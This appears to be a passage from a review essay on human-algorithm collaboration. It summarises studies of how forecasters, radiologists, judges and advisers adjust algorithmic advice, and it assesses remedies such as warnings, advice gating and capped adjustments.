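Larger changes helped more in the four companies' records. People who always give the algorithm the same weight would produce that pattern too, so the records don't rule out naïve advice weighting. In the earlier example, the private feature is worth either 75 units or 3, and the participant misreads everything else by 26 units in one direction or the other. She always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.35. When the feature is worth 75, she raises the forecast by 66 or 32 units, and both changes help. When it is worth 3, she either raises the forecast by 19 units or lowers it by 15, which is the wrong direction, and both changes hurt.

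Optimism explains why upward adjustments did so much worse than downward ones. Constant weighting doesn't, since it would apply equally to good and bad news. Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters expect too much from promotions and price cuts, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. A forecaster who is optimistic about every product could also make her adjustments too uniform, by adding 10% to every forecast.

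Incentives can have the same effect without anyone misjudging demand. The drug company preferred to forecast too high, even though its forecasters said they were aiming for accuracy. By contrast, Fildes and colleagues cite a survey by Sanders and Manrodt (1994) in which 70.4% of American respondents preferred to forecast too low. They also cite a study of a large multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. At Zara, managers' pay rose with the revenue they brought in, so a conflict between their interests and the algorithm's objective is a less likely explanation.

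People may also change forecasts to show that they are working. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny changes that seemed to them like a forecaster's way of showing involvement. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then accept the later ones once they have made enough changes to justify the meeting. This is only an anecdote, but a company could easily check it by shuffling the order in which products are reviewed.

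Forecasters also make changes because they see patterns in random movements. Those in these meetings had a story for almost every rise and fall in sales, and a plausible story feels like private information to the person who tells it. Feedback may not stop these changes. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making unnecessary changes even though a screen showed that the changes made their forecasts worse and cost them money.

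Researchers need to know why people made each change to tell these habits apart. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three had software with space for notes, yet the forecasters couldn't use their notes to explain what they had done.

Suppose the planner had cut the forecast by 35 units in each of two months, and had written "café closing, 40 units" beside one cut and nothing beside the other. Her notes would then be evidence that she changes the forecast as much without news as with it. If she were an optimist, her cuts would tend to be smaller than her notes justified and her increases larger. If she were mainly trying to look busy, she would make many small changes without noting a reason.

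## Do doctors, court judges and other experts use their extra information well?

Company records rarely show what a forecaster knew when she changed a number. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by controlling what each expert could see. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so the history was private information available only to the radiologists. They knew this from the instructions.

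For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability that it was present and said whether to follow it up. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Many findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, who could also be wrong.

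Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each and never saw the same patient twice. This design gives a clean estimate of the average effect but can't show how one radiologist changes her mind about one patient. Another 33 read all 60 patients four times, once with each combination of information, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. That design didn't rely on them forgetting their first reading, but a second look alone might have changed their answers. The average effects were similar in all three groups.

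### A better AI that didn't help

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have scored 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate.

The clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. In the experiment, they appeared to make this small gain whether or not they had the AI's help. They could use their private information but couldn't combine it with the AI's.

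The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It helped when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and hurt when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. Chance could explain part of this difference between radiologists, since an unusually good first answer tends to be followed by a worse one. Chance less easily explains the difference by AI probability, because that probability stayed the same each time a radiologist looked at the X-ray.

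Someone who used the AI correctly would ignore an uninformative score. So if seeing scores in a certain range makes people less accurate, that is evidence that they are using the AI incorrectly.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues modelled each revision in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

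log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI would be to give this score if the finding were present than if it were absent. With b and d both equal to 1, and the strength worked out correctly, this is Bayes' rule. The radiologists' behaviour fitted b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. (These numbers multiply the logarithm of the evidence, so b isn't a weight of advice.)

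The other mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The radiologist's assessment and the AI's score are based on the same X-ray, so if the same shadow has affected both, the score gives her little new information. This overlap appears as correlated errors in the formula for the best weight. In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignored the overlap and treated the AI as an independent second opinion.

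Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, for each of two patients. For both, the AI gives a score that is four times as common when the finding is present as when it is absent. The first patient's score reflects something she missed, while the second's reflects only a shadow she has already taken into account.

| | AI noticed something new | AI saw the same shadow |
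|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Correct final estimate | 50% | 20% |
| Final estimate if she ignores the overlap | 50% | 50% |
| Final estimate if she also underweights the AI (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 30% | 30% |

She ends at 30% for both patients, which is too low for one and too high for the other. This is close to naïve advice weighting. The table also shows why telling her to trust the AI more could backfire. If she gave its evidence full weight but still ignored the overlap, her estimate would be right for the first patient but even less accurate for the second.

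Ignoring the overlap can even lead her to revise her probability in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives 60% when a shadow like the one she has seen is real, a score of 30% should lower her probability, even if only 10% of patients have the finding. In the experiment, AI scores between 20% and 60% led radiologists to raise their probabilities on average, when correct use would have lowered them.

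Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what a radiologist who ignored the overlap would do, then measured how much the AI actually changed the error. Errors range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| What ignoring the overlap would lead her to do | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, no further than she should | 25% | −0.095 |
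| Move the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Move the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, so the average does not show the large improvement in a quarter of the readings.

This part of the study deserves more caution than the average effects. The researchers hadn't registered the model in advance, and nobody can observe what a radiologist has noticed in an image. The researchers used machine learning to estimate the correct answer from the AI's scores and the probabilities that radiologists gave without the AI. If a radiologist noticed something that her probabilities didn't reflect, the estimate of how much the AI added would be wrong.

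The radiologists also differed a lot, and 48% improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically improved more.

### Why they would divide the cases

It may be better not to ask people to combine two opinions if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the cheapest arrangement for one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs. After the AI scores a case, the hospital can accept the score, send the case to a radiologist who doesn't see the score, or send it to one who does. It chooses the option with the lowest total cost, which is the expected cost of errors plus, if it uses a radiologist, about $10 for their time.

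Having a radiologist use the AI's predictions is rarely the best option. When the predictions are confident, radiologists do better with them than without them, but the AI alone does better still. When the predictions are uncertain, radiologists do better without them. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

How to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If it is less than $100, the AI should read nearly all cases. If it is high enough, radiologists should read about half, most of them without seeing the AI's score. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's opinion with their own, the AI would read 21% of cases alone even at $10,000 per missed diagnosis, but radiologists would read most of the rest with its help.

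The recommendation to have people and AI work separately is therefore a response to the mistakes, and training that corrected them would weaken the case for it. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several, and it assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. In practice, a radiologist who received only cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain would soon realise this and might read them differently.

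### Court judges and the outcomes nobody sees

In many American courts, the court judge sees a risk score and a recommendation when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The first randomised field trial of such a score covered 1,891 cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, reports that court judges in the trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and that their decisions were no more accurate than those of court judges who didn't see it.

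A court judge may override an algorithm even when she accepts its ranking of defendants, because she is more willing to release people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each court judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, it compares misconduct among the people she released with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct means that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. The study covers a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows court judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

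A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so if the court judge detained someone whom the algorithm would have released, no one knows what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. One simple solution is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but that ignores the private information the researcher wants to study, such as a courtroom threat that led the court judge to detain someone.

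Angelova and colleagues instead used the fact that defendants were assigned to court judges more or less at random, so each court judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose three court judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants with low scores, and 12%, 13% and 14% of those released then commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by one point for every 10 points in the release rate, so an algorithm that released all the low-scoring defendants would have a misconduct rate of about 15%. A court judge who releases the same share of defendants overall as the algorithm but has a misconduct rate of 17% has done 2 points worse than the algorithm.

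The method depends on extending a trend beyond the data, although several ways of extending it gave similar results. Without that extension, the data barely narrow down the share of court judges who did worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%.

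One study found that 90% of court judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, court judges' discretion raised misconduct among defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the court judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the sample included only 62 court judges, so the group that beat the algorithm is about six people.

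### What the better court judges did differently

The two groups of court judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, though the better court judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Override rates therefore wouldn't have identified the better court judges, just as an average weight of 0.6 didn't distinguish the three planners.

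To test whether private information explained the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information that the original algorithm used. The model captures how a court judge usually treats a given record, without her inconsistency from case to case, so it should do at least as well as she does if she knows nothing beyond the record. The better court judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably using information outside the record. The others did worse than their model, so whatever else influenced them was mostly noise.

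Some of that noise is identifiable. The weaker court judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, a weak predictor, and too little on aggravating factors in the pretrial report, which are strong predictors. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that case was irrelevant to the later defendants' risk. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

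Like Zara's managers, these court judges responded strongly to the wrong things. They did not apply the same weight to every case, so uniform adjustment can't fully explain poor overrides. It may matter less where people meet the defendant and can be swayed by the story they hear.

Risk scores are not always more accurate than court judges. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in which a widely used score made more classification errors than court judges working alone because it recommended cash bail too often. The 90% figure comes from one city and one algorithm, and the same court judges would compare better with a worse algorithm.

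### Screeners and college advisers

Child-welfare screeners appear to have done better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a Pennsylvania county where workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score based on the family's official records. For a time, a technical fault fed the algorithm some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

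The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers had followed mistaken scores less often than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval, so they were not simply following whatever score they were shown.

The workers' overrides did reflect the facts of the case. But the workers could consult a family's records as well as listen to the caller, so they may have noticed a history that the faulty score had missed. That is a valuable check on a broken algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they would also have improved on a working one, as the planner does when she hears about the café.

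In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for that kind of knowledge among college advisers at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial, 520 students got intensive advising backed by an algorithm that flagged those at risk, and 517 got ordinary advising. The intensive programme raised average grades by 0.16 points and the graduation rate by 7%. Five advisers ran it and recorded which of 20 actions they took at each meeting, such as recommending a schedule or sending the student to career counselling.

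To test whether advisers' choices reflected extra information, Schechtman and colleagues paired students who had nearly identical records when they enrolled. Suppose an adviser drew up a degree plan for only one student in a pair. If that choice reflected nothing beyond the records, swapping which student was recorded as having the plan should leave the link between degree plans and later grades about as strong as before. The researchers made many random swaps, and when the real link was stronger than almost all the swapped ones, they concluded that the advisers' choices reflected information missing from the records.

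Five of the 20 actions passed the test. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisers took, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of actions were "potentially expertly targeted". That is an upper estimate at best, since it counts every use of those five actions. An action could also pass the test because it changed grades without the adviser having any special knowledge, or because the student had asked for help. Schechtman and colleagues prove that these possibilities can't be told apart using data of this kind.

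Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. For example, students whose adviser told them to correct their schedules were less likely to get high grades. The advisers may have spotted students who were already in trouble, but the numbers alone would look the same if the advice had done harm.

Another weakness is that the researchers matched students on their records at enrolment, so an adviser who stepped in because of last term's poor grades would seem to have private information, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades. The advisers' written notes are better evidence. They mention money problems and personal circumstances. In one case, an adviser found nearby classrooms for a student who couldn't walk far because of a medical condition, a need that no enrolment record would have suggested.

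### Following a score to avoid blame

All these studies treat following an algorithm as a sign that someone believes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a different reason for following it. A recommendation becomes the default, and a mistake made against it may be worse for the decision-maker than the same mistake made with no recommendation.

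Suppose a court judge thinks releasing someone who reoffends is twice as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't have. If she gives these mistakes weights of 100 and 50, she releases a defendant when 100p is less than 50(1 − p), where p is his risk of reoffending, so her limit is a risk of 33%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention. If she releases him and he reoffends, newspapers will ask why she overruled it, so she gives that mistake a weight of 200. Her limit falls to 20%, and she will detain a man whose risk she puts at 25%, even if the algorithm hasn't changed her estimate.

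In the model, people therefore follow recommendations too closely. They still override a recommendation when they have strong private information, but when that information is only moderately strong, overriding isn't worth the trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should make a recommendation only when there is high confidence that it will improve on the person's own decision.

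*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that court judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. The algorithm's information was no better before the vote, so the judges' belief in it probably had not changed. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often brought little benefit.

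Concern about blame can also make court judges more likely to release defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which court judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She thinks court judges felt safer because they could share responsibility if something went wrong. A lenient recommendation might also persuade a court judge that the defendant is less dangerous, so this is less clear evidence of the effect of blame than the change around elections.

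Fear of blame explains the radiologists' behaviour less well. A doctor who feared missing something might take whichever probability was higher, her own or the AI's. But the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and Agarwal and colleagues found that their own model fitted the data better than this rule. The study used past cases, though, so the radiologists didn't risk being sued. In ordinary practice, they have more reason to worry about overruling the AI.

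### How people and AI do together

Like the radiologists, people working with AI often fail to beat whichever of the two is better alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 370 results, people and AI together performed an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, but 0.64 better than people alone.

Both comparisons matter because hospitals face different choices. A hospital that would otherwise have no AI can expect its doctors to improve with it, though this isn't guaranteed, as the radiologists' results show. If a hospital could instead let the AI decide alone, it needs to know whether involving doctors improves the decisions, and on average it doesn't.

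The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks, like those of the radiologists and court judges, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

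People may still have something to add despite these averages. The ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have outperformed either alone, and a few court judges did outperform the algorithm. More recent syntheses differ on how often that potential is realised. The health-care meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues favoured using people and AI together. For the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely too much on the scores.

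## What makes adjustments follow the case?

A remedy for uniform adjustments should make the planner rely more on the forecast when it is more accurate than she is, and less when she knows something the forecast leaves out.

Researchers often measure only whether a remedy makes people use algorithms more. *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises several such experiments. Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate Airbnb prices and found that performance pay made them rely more on an algorithm's advice. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) gave managers feedback on their own hiring performance, which raised delegation to a hiring algorithm from 34% to 50%.

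Relying more on the algorithm helps if people underuse it in nearly every case, but otherwise it can make their estimates worse. In the simplified demand model, where the private feature is worth either 75 units or 3, weights of 0.28 and 0.37 on the algorithm produce a typical error of 23.0 units. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the error to 25.1, because it adds more error on products where the feature is worth 75 units than it removes on those where it is worth 3.

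### Telling people what the algorithm uses

In their second experiment, with 521 participants, Balakrishnan and colleagues added one sentence saying which feature the algorithm used. The weight participants put on the algorithm fell from 0.28 to about 0.18 for products with valuable private information and rose from 0.37 to about 0.45 for the others. The gap between the two weights tripled and prediction error fell by 25%, but their average barely changed, so average reliance alone would not have shown the effect.

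Participants still treated the two kinds of product too similarly. In the simplified model, the best weight on the algorithm's advice is 0.11 for one kind and 0.99 for the other. Participants came close to 0.11 for the first kind, but for the second, where they should have almost copied the algorithm, they moved less than halfway towards its advice. They may have understood what the algorithm lacked but still trusted their own reading of the feature it did use.

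Telling participants how much data the algorithm had learned from did not help. The amount of data may indicate the algorithm's general quality, but it is the same for every product, so it gives participants no reason to treat one product differently from another.

To write the sentence, a designer needs to know only the algorithm's inputs, not what the user knows. This is harder when there are hundreds of inputs, because few people would read the full list. Guo and Spiess (2026) study a related design, in which an algorithm highlights features of a case and a person makes the decision. They find value in choosing the features to suit the context instead of highlighting the same ones every time. For a hiring manager, for example, the algorithm might highlight one applicant's employment gap and another's unusual qualification.

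There doesn't seem to be a field test of the one-sentence version. Showing people more of an algorithm's workings can have a different effect. MIT Sloan describes a study by DeStefano, Kellogg, Menietti and Vendraminelli at a large fashion company, where decision-makers accepted less advice from a model they could inspect than from one they couldn't, possibly because people who see how a model works believe they understand it. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right advice.

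### Adding to the forecast instead of averaging

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues cut error by 34% by encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This divide-and-conquer strategy makes people's adjustments large when they know a lot and small when they know little, without requiring them to choose a weight.

The strategy works only if the algorithm handles its own inputs well, as it did in the experiments. Some of the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software whose forecasts were little more accurate than repeating the last period's sales. A planner there who corrected only for private information would leave the software's obvious mistakes in place.

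She also has to put a number on what she knows. That is easy if she knows about a café that buys 40 units a month, but harder if she has heard a rumour that a competitor is about to open nearby. She has to start from the forecast too, and in experiments by Rader and colleagues, seeing bad advice first made people less accurate. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the strategy online, not in a company.

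### Flagging the cases where the algorithm is weak

A designer who doesn't know what private information people have may still know where the algorithm is likely to fail. Suppose the planner's software learned from products that cost between €5 and €20. A €12 product is an inlier because it resembles those products, while a €60 product is an outlier, so the software has to extrapolate.

*Warnings and Endorsements*, a paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, finds that people's adjustments to an AI's predictions are too similar for inliers and outliers. In an online experiment, participants who saw both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. People could apparently adjust reasonably when every case needed a similar adjustment, but had trouble switching between small and large ones.

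In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, which told people when a case was an inlier, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. If that halving applied to the first experiment, people who saw both kinds of case would still be about 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one. The messages also helped in a third experiment, which used cases just outside the range of the training data.

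A designer needs only the range of the training data to produce these warnings. But they don't show the planner which way to change the forecast or by how much, and none will appear in the month when the café closes if the product and its past sales look normal.

The special issue's introduction also describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the task, and did especially well when the evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. This is some evidence that people can use signs of an algorithm's weakness in real work settings, although the evaluators had to notice the inconsistencies themselves.

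Another possible sign of weakness is that a second, equally accurate model gives a different answer. This can happen often. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on slightly different years of applications to a selective US university. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and turned it into a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

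The admissions officers did not see this uncertainty, because Lee and colleagues showed them only one model's score for each application. The model was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which one it was. When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

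The officers may have put no weight on the arbitrary part of the score, but admission was so rare that the results are also compatible with the higher score raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter. If the true effect was zero, the officers may have had good reason, since they could read recommendation letters and school reports that the models lacked. But they may also have ignored the useful part of the score. This can't be checked, because admissions decisions have no correct answer.

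To test the effect of displaying the uncertainty, the university could show officers both scores for a random half of the applications and check whether they rely on the scores less when the two are far apart. The experiment would need only a second model, which the university already has.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A designer could also decide case by case whether to show the advice. Noti and Chen analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, then always saw an algorithm's prediction. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the advice made the person's prediction worse in 32% of those cases.

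In Noti and Chen's system, a person reads a description of a defendant and predicts what the defendant will do. One algorithm makes its own prediction, and a second, the advising policy, then determines whether the person sees it. The person can revise their prediction only if they see the algorithm's. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people, each labeled by whether the algorithm's prediction was closer than the person's to what the defendant did.

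They tested it online with 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants:

| When people saw the advice | Mean squared error | Violators wrongly rated low-risk | Others wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 36% | 53% |
| Always, after a first prediction | 0.230 | 42% | 38% |
| At random | 0.245 | 44% | 39% |
| When the policy chose to show it | 0.219 | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.175 | 38% | 20% |

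The last row is an upper limit on performance, because it depends on knowing the outcome, which nobody does in advance. The policy showed the advice in only 37% of cases, yet people made smaller errors than when they always saw it. The algorithm alone still did better, with an error of about 0.20.

Despite the improvement, people who had used the policy mistakenly classed as low-risk 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw the advice.

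The way Noti and Chen trained the policy may explain this. About 30% of defendants in the data broke their terms. For the other 70%, the lower of two predictions is always closer to the outcome. If the proportions were similar in the experiment, a crude rule that showed the advice whenever it was lower than the person's own prediction would have been right at least 70% of the time. Noti and Chen's policy was right 74% of the time, so it may mostly have learned to lower predictions. It probably did more than that, because squared error, which penalises overconfident predictions, still fell.

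People also followed the advice much more when they saw it less often. Their score on a measure of the advice's influence was 0.81 when the policy determined when they saw it and 0.32 when they always saw it. But the score was 0.77 when the advice appeared at random, so they seem to have responded mostly to its rarity. The policy set which cases warranted more reliance, and people followed almost any advice it showed them.

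This is a problem if users have private information. The policy uses only the description of the case, the two predictions and what it learned from past cases. If the planner writes down 150 when the forecast is 200, the policy can't distinguish news about the café from a misreading of the sales records. The designer also needs a large record of unaided predictions and their outcomes, and each user has to make a first prediction every time. Noti and Chen's participants worked online from written descriptions, so the experiment didn't test whether the policy would suppress or protect useful private knowledge.

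McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also allow an algorithm to send no recommendation. They choose recommendations by their expected effect on the person's decision, and they derive versions of this method that limit the worst possible result when training data are scarce. They tested the method in an online experiment that simulated hiring.

Showing people an AI's uncertain predictions can help in some tasks and hurt in others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the remaining cases along with its predictions. The fact-checkers underused the AI more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. In the earlier study of radiologists, people usually did better without the AI's uncertain predictions. Designers therefore need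 to measure how people respond to uncertain advice in a particular job before deciding to hide it.

### Making the algorithm look more confident than it is

If people don't move far enough towards good advice, a designer could exaggerate the algorithm's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, including identifying the period of a painting and deciding whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale and could then move their own. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and was right about 80% of the time.

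People changed their answers in roughly half of all cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a person would move and another to predict how far. They then used both to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. If c is the AI's real confidence in its answer, the displayed confidence c′ satisfies

log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β

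where α and β cannot be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, to take an invented example, the display turns 60% into 79% and 90% into 99%. The AI's answer itself never changes.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence improved people's final predictions in all four tasks. People who saw its actual confidence were right only 74% to 77% of the time after the advice, while the AI was right 80% of the time, so pushing people towards its advice should help on average.

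Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display misleads people, and they say the method isn't suitable for practical use. It might also stop working once people get feedback. Their participants never learned whether individual answers were right, but a planner would notice that forecasts labelled 99% certain failed one month in ten, and she might then discount all of them.

The method also does little to make people's adjustments follow their private information. A designer needs data on how people respond to advice, but the formula itself uses only the AI's confidence, so it would push the planner towards 200 in the month when the café closes as well as in ordinary months. Exaggeration also makes advice that is confident and wrong more persuasive. Vodrahalli and colleagues' model predicted that people were most likely to change their answers when they received such advice, partly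 because most people had started with the right answer.

A designer can allow for imperfect compliance without lying. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* presents a mathematical framework for choosing recommendations when people follow them only some of the time. Suppose the algorithm's best plan is to cut a price and order extra stock. If the manager usually accepts price cuts but ignores advice on stock, the shop will run out of stock, so it may be better to recommend leaving the price unchanged. The designer has to know how often people follow each kind of recommendation.

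### Limiting how much people can change

Another approach is to cap the size of a person's adjustment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who had earlier documented algorithm aversion, studied this as a way to make people more willing to use imperfect algorithms. The special issue's introduction cites their paper as evidence that giving people more control reduces algorithm aversion. If planners would otherwise abandon the forecast, a company could gain a lot from letting them change it slightly.

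A cap doesn't help people distinguish between cases, though, and it can prevent the most useful changes. Take the participant who always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.35 and misreads the public feature by 26 units in either direction. With a cap of 20 units, her adjustments change as follows:

| Private feature | Best adjustment | Adjustments without a cap | Adjustments with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
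| Worth 75 units | +75 | +66 or +32 | +20 or +20 |
| Worth 3 units | +3 | +19 or −15 | +19 or −15 |

The cap blocks only the adjustments she makes for a good reason, and her typical error rises from 25 units to 41. The four companies' records are consistent with this result, since larger changes were more often in the right direction than smaller ones.

A cap would work better against people who occasionally make huge changes out of optimism. To set it, a designer needs to know the largest change that private information could justify. A limit of 10 units would stop the planner from correctly subtracting the café's 40, but a limit of 40 would allow almost any change she is likely to make in an ordinary month.

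### Asking for the missing information

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose that companies ask people what the algorithm has missed and let the algorithm adjust the forecast, instead of having people change it themselves. The planner would enter −40 in the month when the café closes and 0 in an ordinary month.

A company that keeps these answers can also correct them. It could use past months to fit

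actual sales − A = b × stated adjustment + error

Suppose the planner tends to overreact to bad news, entering −60 when the true effect averages −40. Her records would give b = 2/3, so the next time she enters −60, the company subtracts 40 from the forecast. In a month when she has no news and enters 0, it leaves the forecast unchanged. The value of b stays constant, but it applies only to her private information, so the final forecast still follows the case.

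The company needs enough past adjustments to estimate b, which may take years if customers rarely close. It also needs the planner to enter 0 when she knows nothing new. If she enters −15 for last week's slow sales, the company will count those sales twice unless its records show that such entries are usually worthless.

According to the special issue's introduction, Flicker (2025) takes a similar approach to stock orders. His method corrects a manager's forecast for bias and converts it into a probability distribution of demand, which a company can use to choose the order. Across eight experiments, some using images or sounds as private information, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms he compared it with.

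The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers.

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier experiment, also at a car parts retailer, letting merchants override the tool's decisions lowered profit on average. People may do better when they supply a forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much stock to hold. But the results come from separate experiments, so something else could explain the difference. The introduction also cites the newer experiment as a reason for companies to judge such systems by profit as well as forecast accuracy. A manager who corrected the forecasts for only a few expensive parts could raise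 profit considerably while hardly changing the average error.
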